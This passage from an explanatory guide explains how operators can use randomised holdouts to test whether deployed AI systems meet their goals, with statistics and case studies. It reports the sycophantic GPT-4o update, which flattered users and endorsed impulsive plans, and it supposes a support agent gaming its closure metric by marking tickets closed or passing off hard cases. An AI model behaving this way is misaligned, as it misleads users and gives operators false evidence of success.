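# Measuring whether deployed AI systems achieve their goals by holding out comparison groups

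## Why an operator's own figures cannot show whether the system works

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of people or tasks that an operator keeps away from its system, so that their results indicate what would have happened without it. Medicine has long used the idea in controlled trials, and large websites use it every day in A/B tests. According to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a platform with over ten million monthly users runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. The same method can show whether an AI system achieves what its operator deployed it for.

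Operators mostly judge their systems by a key performance indicator (KPI), a number that arrives quickly and that the organisation rewards, such as clicks or support tickets closed. The goal is the outcome the operator wanted from the system, and it tends to come later and be harder to measure. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the specialists all agreed that platforms care most about long-term results, while a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

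### An invented support agent

Suppose a company sells household appliances online and deploys an AI agent, a language model that reads a customer's ticket, looks up the order, replies and closes the ticket on its own. The KPI is the share of tickets closed within an hour. The goal is for customers' problems to stay solved, which the company measures as the share of problems solved and not reopened within 30 days. Human staff, who used to handle all customers, still handle a randomly chosen holdout.

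| Invented figures | With the agent | Holdout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed within an hour (KPI) | 80% | 45% | +35 points |
| Problems solved and not reopened within 30 days (goal) | 70% | 71% | −1 point |

The agent has made the company much faster at closing tickets but no better at solving problems. With the agent, four tickets in five close within the hour and seven problems in ten stay solved, but the staff alone solve 71% of problems for good. A manager who sees only the figures for customers with the agent has good reason to be pleased, because those figures don't include how well the staff do alone.

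Real deployments can show a similar but less extreme pattern. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 support workers at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. A randomly chosen group of them supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests. Chats the agent could handle became 16.8% shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same issue within seven days, but they rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

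### Two outcomes, of which one ever happens

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. For each customer, Y(1) is the outcome with the system and Y(0) is the outcome without it. In the invented company, each is 1 if the problem stays solved and 0 if it does not. The effect of the agent on that customer is Y(1) − Y(0). If a customer went to the agent, the company can look up Y(1) but not Y(0), the counterfactual, because it never took place.

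Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe the same unit's outcome both with and without the treatment, so nobody can observe the effect. More detailed logs do not help, because the missing outcome never happened. Holland also argued that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The invented agent has no effect on the goal when compared with human staff, but it would presumably show a large benefit when compared with leaving tickets unanswered.

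Each way around the problem relies on an assumption. The most common method is to compare the same people before and after the launch, which assumes that nothing else would have changed in the meantime. That assumption is safe for a light switch, Holland's own example, but risky for a support desk.

Before-and-after figures can overstate a system's effect. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier Taobao trial in which Alibaba gave about half of 5,940 support workers, chosen at random, an assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions. Among the workers who got it, the average chat fell from 534 seconds in the four weeks before the launch to 508 in the four weeks after, a saving of about 27 seconds. Measured against workers who did not have the assistant, its effect was a saving of about 6 seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.11 points from before to after,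 of which about 0.04 was due to the assistant. The two calculations average the data somewhat differently, so they are only roughly comparable, but most of the improvement would apparently have happened without the assistant. One likely reason is practice, since all these workers were in their first year on the job.

Another way round is to compare customers who used the system with customers who did not. Holland's algebra shows what goes wrong. If the effect is the same for everyone, then

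raw difference = true effect + (average Y(0) of those who used the system − average Y(0) of those who did not).

The part in brackets is the difference that would have existed without the agent. Suppose the invented company had no holdout, and its software sent password resets to the agent and refund disputes to the staff. If the staff would have solved 90% of the resets but solve only 60% of the disputes, an agent that adds nothing will appear to add 30 percentage points.

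### What random assignment buys

Random assignment removes the bracketed part on average. If a lottery decides who goes to the agent, every customer has the same chance of being in that group, whatever their Y(1) and Y(0). The expected average outcome in the agent group is therefore the average Y(1) of all customers, and the expected average in the holdout is the average Y(0) of all customers. The difference between them is the average treatment effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). Athey and Imbens (2016) give the short proof in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* and trace it to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The proof assumes that one customer's assignment doesn't affect other customers' outcomes, which is doubtful when they all wait in the same queue.

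Four invented customers are enough to check the claim by hand. This table shows each customer's outcome both with the system and without it, although a real company could never know both.

| Customer | Y(1), with agent | Y(0), without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The average effect is −0.25. A random draw sends two of the four to the agent and holds out the other two, and there are six possible draws. The difference between the two groups' averages is 0 in the three draws that send A to the agent and −0.5 in the three that hold A out. The six results average −0.25, the true effect, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased, but no single draw gives that figure. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) makes the general point that random assignment can, by bad luck, put all the customers who were going to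 do well in one group.

The standard error measures how much luck of this kind to expect. It is the typical distance between the estimate and its average over all the draws the lottery could have produced, and for the four customers it is 0.25, as large as the effect itself. A real company sees only one draw, so it estimates the standard error from the spread of outcomes within each group:

standard error ≈ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀),

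where s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the outcome in the agent group and the holdout, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of customers in them. Athey and Imbens note that this formula errs on the side of caution. When the system affects some people more than others, the true standard error is smaller, by an amount that nobody can estimate properly because it depends on seeing both outcomes for the same person.

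A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above it. If the invented company has 10,000 customers in each group, the standard error on each of its two differences is about 0.64 points. The interval for the KPI runs from 33.7 to 36.3 points, so the agent clearly closes tickets faster. The interval for the goal runs from −2.3 to +0.3 points. The company cannot be sure that the agent does any harm, but it has good evidence against an improvement of half a point or more.

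The 95% describes the method. If the company could repeat the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true effect. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it, a reading that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) count among the standard mistakes in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies of how people read statistics, found that a high proportion of readers overstate how certain an interval is.

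### Credit for what would have happened anyway

An operator's figures can credit a system with decisions people made on their own, and the best-known demonstration of this comes from advertising. eBay used to pay search engines to show its adverts above the ordinary results. People clicked on them and then bought things, so reports based on clicks attributed the sales to the adverts. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested this by switching the adverts off.

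The first test covered searches that contained the word "eBay". In March 2012 eBay stopped paying for adverts on these searches on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines, and kept paying on Google for comparison. Free search results picked up 99.5% of the lost clicks. Anyone who types "eBay" into a search engine is already trying to reach eBay, so people had clicked the advert because it was the first link on the page.

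Adverts on other searches, such as those for product names, seemed more likely to bring in new business. eBay switched these adverts off in some American regions for 60 days and left them on elsewhere. Sales in the two sets of regions did not differ measurably. The usual analysis, which relates sales to advertising spending in ordinary business data, had estimated the return on these adverts at over 4,100%, or more than 41 dollars of profit for each dollar spent. The experiment showed a return of −63%, a loss of 63 cents on the dollar. The usual estimate was wrong because people who are about to buy something also search for it, so spending and sales rise together whether or not the adverts persuade anybody. The adverts did increase sales to new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who were going to buy anyway. The experiments measured only short-term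 sales, so they could have missed some slower benefit.

Such adverts can work. Coviello, Gneezy and Goette (2017), in *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, ran a similar test with Edmunds.com, a much smaller company than eBay, and found that more than half of the paid traffic disappeared when the adverts stopped. In a summary on VoxEU, they suggest that the missing visitors probably went to competitors who had bid on the word "Edmunds". Counting paid clicks would have made the adverts look effective at both companies. Only switching them off showed that Edmunds.com was gaining visitors from its adverts, while eBay was paying for visitors it would have had anyway.

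Statistical models that adjust for differences between people who saw an advert and people who did not can still badly misestimate the advert's effect. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, took 663 large experiments at Facebook and tried to recover the results without using the randomisation, relying instead on modern methods and over 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For outcomes late on the path to a purchase, the experiments found that adverts raised the outcome by a median of 6%, and the model-based estimates missed by a median of 62 percentage points. For the earliest outcomes, the median increase was 28% and the median error was 115 points. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods, because the data did not include the information Facebook's auction used to decide who saw an advert. Few operators have even this much data about each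 customer, but one that records exactly how its system chose whom to serve is in a better position.

Outsiders judging a system have the same difficulty. In *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*, Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024) argue that regulators will learn little about how recommender algorithms affect people from platform data alone, and need experiments on the platforms. They think the same holds for generative AI.

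### A true effect on the wrong outcome

People often confuse the lack of a comparison group with the choice of a poor measure. The invented company could measure its goal accurately, find that 70% of problems stay solved, and credit the agent without knowing how many would have stayed solved without it. Or it could run a flawless holdout but record only how fast tickets close. It would then have a sound estimate of a real effect, 35 points with a narrow interval, but still not know whether the agent solves anybody's problem. An agent that immediately gave every ticket a plausible answer and marked it closed would score very well.

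A holdout deals with the first mistake, but it deals with the second only if the company includes the goal among the outcomes it measures in both groups, which randomisation alone does not ensure.

An experiment also cannot settle what the goal is. In the earlier Taobao trial, the assistant helped workers identify the customer's issue 8.2% faster and raised ratings slightly, but made no significant difference to how many customers came back with the same issue within three days. Ni and colleagues conclude that a company that measures only resolution will miss part of the assistant's value, since customers also care how the service feels. That argument is fair if Alibaba's goal included a pleasant chat, but if the goal was only to solve problems, the trial found no sign of progress. The invented company has already chosen its goal, so the result that counts for it is the −1.

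Operators mostly use four tools to get such a result. A holdout gives the average effect of a system on the people it serves. When customers affect one another, a switchback turns the system on and off for a whole queue or market over randomly assigned periods. An uplift model estimates which kinds of people or tasks the system helps and which it harms, like customers B and C above, whose effects don't show in the average. When the operator cannot run an experiment, off-policy evaluation uses the logs of one version of a system to estimate how another version would have done.

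## Stating the goal and choosing what to measure

Before a holdout test starts, the operator should write down which outcomes it will compare and when it will measure each one. These outcomes should be the goal itself, the KPI that the operator will watch anyway, and a few measures of harm.

An operator that chooses which outcome to measure after seeing the results will usually find one that seems to have improved. If it tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, and the system affects none of them, it has a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

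### A plan for the support agent

The invented appliance company might start from a purpose such as "the agent should solve customers' problems". OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) sensibly recommends next picking one workflow, defining what "done" means and measuring it in the system where the work happens. For a support team, its example of "done" is a resolved issue. The company still has to decide what counts as resolved, and its plan might look like this.

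| Role | Outcome (invented) | When the company reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Problem solved and not reopened | 30 days after the customer first writes |
| KPI | Ticket closed | One hour after the customer first writes |
| Harm | Customer refused a refund that the rules allow | 30 days, from a random sample of cases |
| Harm | Customer given unsafe repair advice | Weekly, from a random sample of cases |

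A customer who gives up never reopens the ticket, so the company should not count silence as success. It could instead require evidence that the problem was solved, such as a delivered replacement or the customer's confirmation. It should also count every customer the lottery sent to the agent, including those the agent passed on to staff. Otherwise the agent could improve its score by passing on the hard cases.

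The reading times matter because the KPI can be read before the goal. If the test takes in customers for two weeks, the company knows the effect on speed on day 14 but doesn't know the effect on the goal until day 44. For the month in between, it has only the speed results, which make the system look good.

The company should also decide in advance how much of the goal it would give up for speed. Its 95% interval for the goal ran from −2.3 to +0.3 points. If it would accept a loss of three points in return for much faster service, it can keep the agent, but if it would accept a loss of only one point, it needs a larger test.

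### Four levels of objective

People often say that a platform "maximises engagement", where engagement means clicks, likes, viewing time and so on. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives four possible meanings of the phrase. The paper grew out of a one-day workshop of specialists from industry and universities.

| Level | Use | Typical metric | For the invented agent |
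|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | Ranks the items to show | Predicted chance of a click | Predicted chance of a thumbs-up for each draft reply |
| Launch | Decides whether to release a feature, after 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks | Change in tickets closed within an hour |
| Holdout | Judges a team's work over 6–12 months | Change in daily users | Change in problems that stay solved |
| Topline | Tracks the whole company or team | Total daily users, revenue | Total sales |

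The lower levels exist because software can't act directly on a distant goal. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that the aim of keeping users entertained doesn't determine which post to show a particular person now. The invented agent likewise has to send a reply 30 days before anyone knows whether it worked.

The measures at any two levels can diverge. The value function can diverge from the launch metric because the reply most likely to earn a thumbs-up may be a friendly one that leaves the ticket open. A change that closes tickets faster can pass its launch test without changing the holdout result, and some effects reverse over time. Total sales can rise in a hot summer because people buy fans, even though the holdout shows that the agent contributed nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis that found a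 similar gap, in which users were more likely than average to call the posts with the widest reach "bad for the world".

An operator whose holdout objective is customers' long-term benefit can therefore honestly report that it optimises for that benefit, even if its software chooses each reply to get an immediate thumbs-up.

### Where a measure of the goal can come from

| Source | Cost | Main bias | Sensitivity |
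|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as reopened tickets | Very low | Heavy users dominate, and people do things they later regret | High |
| Item survey: "Did this reply help?" | Low per answer, but few people answer | Wording, and who chooses to answer | Moderate |
| User survey: "Are you happy with us?" | High, because it needs so many answers | Wording and mood | Low |
| Expert review of sampled cases | High per case | The experts' own standards | High for faults they look for |
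| External records, such as refunds paid | Low once linked | Omits whatever nobody records | Depends on how common the event is |

Survey results depend partly on the platform's choices. Cunningham and colleagues report that people can answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others, and that most people choose 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Platforms also train models to predict the answers of people they didn't survey. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation.

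Expert review works well for faults that users can't see or wouldn't report. For an October 2025 update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Language models can do this kind of review cheaply, but their judgments also need checking. When OpenAI used one to find factual errors in its models' answers, human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

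Broad user surveys seldom detect an effect, though they seem closest to what an operator cares about. Cunningham and colleagues found that even substantial changes to ranking typically move well-being, political polarisation and similar attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a major ranking change with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. Satisfaction with the platform is nearly as hard to move.

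These null results are a good reason to choose a narrow goal. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% while general well-being did not change. Similarly, the invented company is more likely to detect a change in solved problems than in customers' happiness. The null results don't prove that ranking is harmless, because a small average effect can include a large effect on a few people, and experiments on individual users don't detect changes in what publishers choose to produce.

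### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI had tested the update on real users before releasing it, and those users had liked it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's responses, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

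Before launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which tracked thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said users of this version were more likely to come back daily.

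Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how clearly they identified the fault. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers and went with the numbers.

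The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test probably measured correctly whether people liked the new version more. Adding users would only have narrowed the interval around the same favourable result. Thumbs ratings were both a reward in training and an outcome in the test, so the test could not independently check them. Comparing the new version with the previous one also limited what OpenAI could learn. The previous version was itself too sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time, so the test could at best have shown that the new one was worse.

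OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy before release, and to give more weight to its testers' judgement.

By August OpenAI had added the missing outcome, a sycophancy score where lower is better. It reports 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. This is a real improvement in what OpenAI measures, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the tests score responses in the same way, they have the same weakness as the thumbs ratings. A drop in sycophancy also doesn't establish that people make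 better decisions.

Progress on measuring long-term usefulness is harder to find. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people leave "having done what you came for" than about time spent, and that it was improving its long-term measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two months later an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo, writing as OpenAI's head of applications, wants ChatGPT to be the app that delivers the most value, not necessarily the one where people spend the most time. The company's 2026 scorecard goes further by counting successful tasks and those that need correction or a person to finish them, but it tracks these over time without a comparison group.

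### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Outsiders can sometimes measure the gap between a platform's value function and its users' wishes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets mainly by predicted engagement. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in a random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

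Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. In the 2023 version of the paper, Milli and colleagues report that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. But in Twitter's own long-running experiment, people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than people with the algorithmic one. A company that measured use would therefore have judged the ranking far more successful than one that asked users what they wanted.

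The audit covered a single period, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Its results are also a reason to be cautious about using stated wishes as the goal. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, anger and partisanship both fell, but partisanship fell almost entirely because people were shown fewer tweets from the other political side.

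A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gap comes from the weight X's ranking has given to replies. Epstein and colleagues compared the values expressed in posts with the stated values of 715 American users. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The study did not test whether this weighting causes the mismatch, and its data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. In a replication, the mismatch held for Democrats but not for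 Republicans.

### Return visits as a measure of value

Many product teams would object that surveys are the wrong standard. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, since a survey answer commits people to nothing and may not predict behaviour. A return visit takes time, and someone who comes back month after month has had plenty of chances to find out whether a product helps. OpenAI makes this argument, treating daily, weekly or monthly returns as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Some people also knew about GPT-4o's faults and still wanted it. Fortune (2026) reported that the model's remaining users revolted when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold.

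A chatbot can bring people back by flattering them as well as by helping them, so return visits are not always good evidence of its value. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more willing to use it again. On seven-point scales, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The study measured intentions rather than later behaviour, but return visits did rise in the GPT-4o test.

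Surveys would not have caught the problem either, because participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better. The main weakness of both ratings and visit counts is that flattery raises them. A better goal measure for this kind of advice would be one the chatbot can't improve by being agreeable, such as whether the two people were on speaking terms a month later.

For the invented company, a return visit can even count against the agent, because a customer who writes again about the same broken washing machine still hasn't had it fixed. A customer who returns the next year to buy a dryer is a better sign, but this counts in the agent's favor only if its customers do so more often than those in the holdout.

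## Designing and running a holdout

Once an operator has written down its goal, it has to decide which people to hold out, how many, for how long, and what they get instead. These choices determine what the final figure means, and most are hard to change after the test begins.

### The unit and the alternative

A lottery can assign people, tasks, teams or whole sites. If the invented appliance company drew lots for each ticket, it would collect results quickly, but a customer with a broken washing machine might reach the agent on Monday and a human on Thursday. The company couldn't then tell which had solved the problem. Its goal covers 30 days of one customer's experience, so it should assign customers. Teams are the better unit when a system changes how staff work, because staff carry habits from one ticket to the next. Sites are the better unit when a system uses something everyone at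 the site shares, such as delivery vans, but a company with 20 warehouses then has only 20 units, regardless of how many parcels it ships.

Each unit also has to stay in its group. Facebook assigns each new user by running their ID through a hash, a calculation that always turns the same ID into the same random-looking number, as Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. That number decides the group, so people stay in it for as long as they keep the account. Browser cookies work much less well. Facebook (2016), which had an interest in selling tests that don't rely on cookies, reported that slightly over half of its users had more than one cookie in the period it studied. Randomly assigning cookies to groups can therefore put one person in both. By Facebook's estimate, an advertiser would need two to three times as many people to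 make up for this.

The operator then chooses what the holdout gets.

| Holdout gets | The difference measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The value of having any service | Seldom acceptable for a support desk |
| The old process, such as human staff | Whether replacing it was worthwhile | The company must keep the old process running |
| A frozen version of the system | What later updates achieved | Old versions decay |
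| The current system without one feature | What that feature adds | The rest of the system goes untested |

Martini (2023), in *Holdouts*, a guide from the experimentation company Eppo, warns against comparing a model trained on the latest data with a frozen one whose data are out of date. An agent frozen in January has no information about a dishwasher that went on sale in June, so the current agent would outperform it even if no design change since January had helped. The invented company should at least give the frozen agent the current catalogue and refund rules. If the company rents its model from a supplier, it may not be able to keep the frozen version running for long, because suppliers retire old versions.

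### One change or many

A holdout can cover a single change or everything a team ships over several months. The second kind, called a cumulative holdout, shows whether the team's work as a whole affected progress toward the goal, but it cannot show which change was responsible.

The holdout can be compared with either of two groups. GrowthBook, another company that sells experimentation software, compares it with ordinary users, who have also been exposed to the experiments that failed. In a "clean-room" design, the operator instead sets aside a further group that receives only the changes the operator decided to launch. GrowthBook argues that any harm from failed experiments is a real effect of a team's work and belongs in the result. That is right when deciding whether to keep funding the team. The clean-room comparison is better for judging the present version of the agent, though it leaves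 fewer users for ordinary testing.

### How many people to hold out

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test will usually find. For an outcome that is either yes or no, such as "solved and not reopened", it is about

2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n_holdout + 1/n_served)),

where p is the share of people with the outcome and the two n's are the group sizes. The square root is the standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the 5% level, and the true effect has to lie another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of estimates to clear the bar.

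With 10,000 customers in each group and p = 0.70, the invented company's first test had a minimum detectable effect of 1.8 points. To detect one point, it has these options:

| Share held out | Customers needed | Of whom held out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65,900 | 32,900 |
| 20% | 102,900 | 20,600 |
| 10% | 182,900 | 18,300 |
| 5% | 347,000 | 17,300 |
| 1% | 1,663,000 | 16,600 |

Holding out a smaller share of customers barely reduces the number held out, because the test needs more customers overall to detect the same effect. To detect a one-point difference, the company has to hold out about 16,500 customers no matter how many the agent serves, since a smaller holdout's average would be too uncertain. Cutting the share from 5% to 1% means holding out about 700 fewer customers but makes the test almost five times as large. Martini therefore advises against 1% holdouts for anyone without Facebook's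 scale.

The share of customers held out also determines how long the test takes. If 10,000 new customers write in each week, an even split needs under seven weeks and a 5% holdout needs about 35. A company that is unsure about a new agent should probably start with the even split and switch to a small holdout later, when it mainly wants to check that the agent still works.

### How long to run it, and how to stop

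A test should cover whole weeks, because people behave differently at weekends. Very short tests also include too large a share of heavy users. Wang (2019) gives the example of a website where half the users visit every day and the other half each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. In a one-day test, two thirds of the participants are heavy users. Doubling the length of the test only halves this bias.

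Effects can change over time. Microsoft's *External Validity of Online Experiments* (2024) took statistically significant results from one week of data and added a second week. The two-week estimate fell outside the first week's 95% interval 9% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.6% expected for a simple average with a stable effect. Some of the gap may come from selecting significant results, which tend to be exaggerated, but Microsoft saw a similar pattern across all results. The interval from a short test accounts only for random sampling error, so it is not good evidence that the effect will be the same next month.

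Novelty is one cause of drift. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Pinterest found that showing notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first, but the effect later settled at 2.5%. To check for novelty, an operator can plot the effect against the number of days since each person first met the system. A steady decline suggests that the novelty is wearing off. A longer test can also reverse a result. Facebook once applied fewer of the ranking rules that demote clickbait and similar material to a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

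The simplest way to end a holdout is to give everyone the system, but some operators first use the last few weeks to measure whether it changed people's habits. Google has used a "post-period", in which both groups receive the same version for a while. Any difference that remains must come from habits people formed earlier. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) calls the method reliable for search adverts but notes that it gives results only after months of treatment. To get results sooner, Google runs a second experiment with newly drawn participants each day. They see the new version too rarely to form habits, so comparing them with people who have had it throughout shows the effect of habit while the test is still running.

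GrowthBook recommends that teams running a cumulative holdout stop adding changes before they read the result. The operator can then release the held-out people and draw a new group. An operator that launched without a holdout can still run a reverse experiment, which takes the feature away from a random group. People who are used to the feature may resent losing it, so the result can differ from that of a holdout at launch.

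### When the groups stop being comparable

The first check is whether the groups are the right size. Suppose the invented company assigns 5% of its 347,000 customers to the holdout and expects 17,350, but its records contain only 16,900. Although that is still 4.87% of customers, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 2,200 tests. Something has probably removed customers from the data, perhaps a logging fault that drops people who telephone instead of writing.

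People missing from a test's data are seldom a random selection. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the news site MSN that increased the number of rotating picture cards from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall, but the group sizes didn't match the planned split. Some people had clicked through the extra cards so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. When the team put them back, the result turned positive. About 6% of Microsoft's tests had mismatched groups. The company now withholds a test's results if a chi-square test comparing the actual group sizes with the planned ones gives a p-value below 0.0005.

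Leakage is harder to see because the group sizes can still be correct. Staff who handle the holdout might paste tickets into the agent to get a draft reply, or a customer might open a second account. If 30% of the holdout in effect receives the system, the measured difference shrinks to 70% of the true effect, and the company needs about twice as many customers to detect it. Signs of leakage include agent activity on held-out tickets and a sudden drop in their handling time on the day the agent launches.

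Long tests often go wrong because people leave. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues drew on Microsoft's experience in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (2016) to warn that unstable cookies, survivorship and selection can account for more of a long-term result than the treatment does. If the agent drives away impatient customers, a survey after six months will reach only the patient ones, and the agent will look popular. It is a warning sign if one group has lost more members than the other, or if the two groups' remaining members differ in traits they had before the test, such as age or past purchases.

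The main protection is to analyse people by the group the lottery assigned them to, whatever happened to them afterwards. Suppose that 10,000 customers are assigned to the agent, and the 2,000 with the hardest problems insist on a human. Of their problems, 54% stay solved, compared with 74% for the 8,000 who remain with the agent. Comparing only those 8,000 with the whole holdout, where 71% stay solved, makes the agent appear three points better. This comparison is biased because the holdout still includes customers with hard problems. Across all 10,000 customers assigned to the agent, 70% of problems stay solved, which is one point lower than in the holdout.

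That −1 is the effect of sending customers to the agent first, which is the policy the company has to decide on. To estimate the effect on customers who stay with the agent, the company can divide −1 by the share who stay, which gives −1 ÷ 0.8 = −1.25 points. This assumes that customers who leave for a human do as well as if they had started with one, which is doubtful if they wasted an hour on the agent first. The same rule applies to people who refuse to be held out.

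### Early looks and many measures

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one look, at a sample size chosen in advance. A manager who checks every day and stops at the first significant result has many chances to find one by luck. If the system has no effect, a single look produces a false alarm 5% of the time, but ten evenly spaced looks produce at least one about 19% of the time. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who keeps looking forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

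Managers can check the results as often as they like if they use always-valid intervals, which were built for the testing company Optimizely and remain correct however often anyone looks. The method resembles a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that the system has no effect. If the claim is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The method calculates the gambler's total from the data by comparing how well a range of possible effects explains the results so far with how well an effect of zero does. It declares an effect only when the total reaches 20 dollars.

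For a difference between two averages, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by roughly

s × √[(1 + s²/τ²)(2 ln 20 + ln(1 + τ²/s²))],

where s is the current standard error and τ is the typical size of effect the operator expects. If the invented company expects effects of about one point, its interval for the goal widens from between −2.3 and +0.3 to between −3.1 and +1.1. That is a high price for a small effect. Large effects show up early, however, and Johari and colleagues prove that with plenty of data and a strict threshold such tests need far fewer observations on average than a fixed-length test of similar power. Adobe has since built a version into its own testing service, as Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe.

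The invented company could use both kinds of interval. It has good reason to check for unsafe repair advice every week, so that measure needs an always-valid interval. It can check its results on the goal once, at the end, using an ordinary interval.

Testing several outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking the results several times does. The usual correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of outcomes, so each of the company's four outcomes would have to be significant at 1.25%. This raises the 2.8 in the sizing formula to about 3.3, and the test then needs about 40% more customers. The company can avoid needing the extra customers by using only the outcome that measures the agent's goal to judge whether the agent has worked.

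### Why launches add up to more than the holdout shows

Teams often find that the gains from their launched changes add up to far more than the effect in their cumulative holdout. Fading novelty and overlap between changes are two reasons, but the most important can be how teams choose what to launch.

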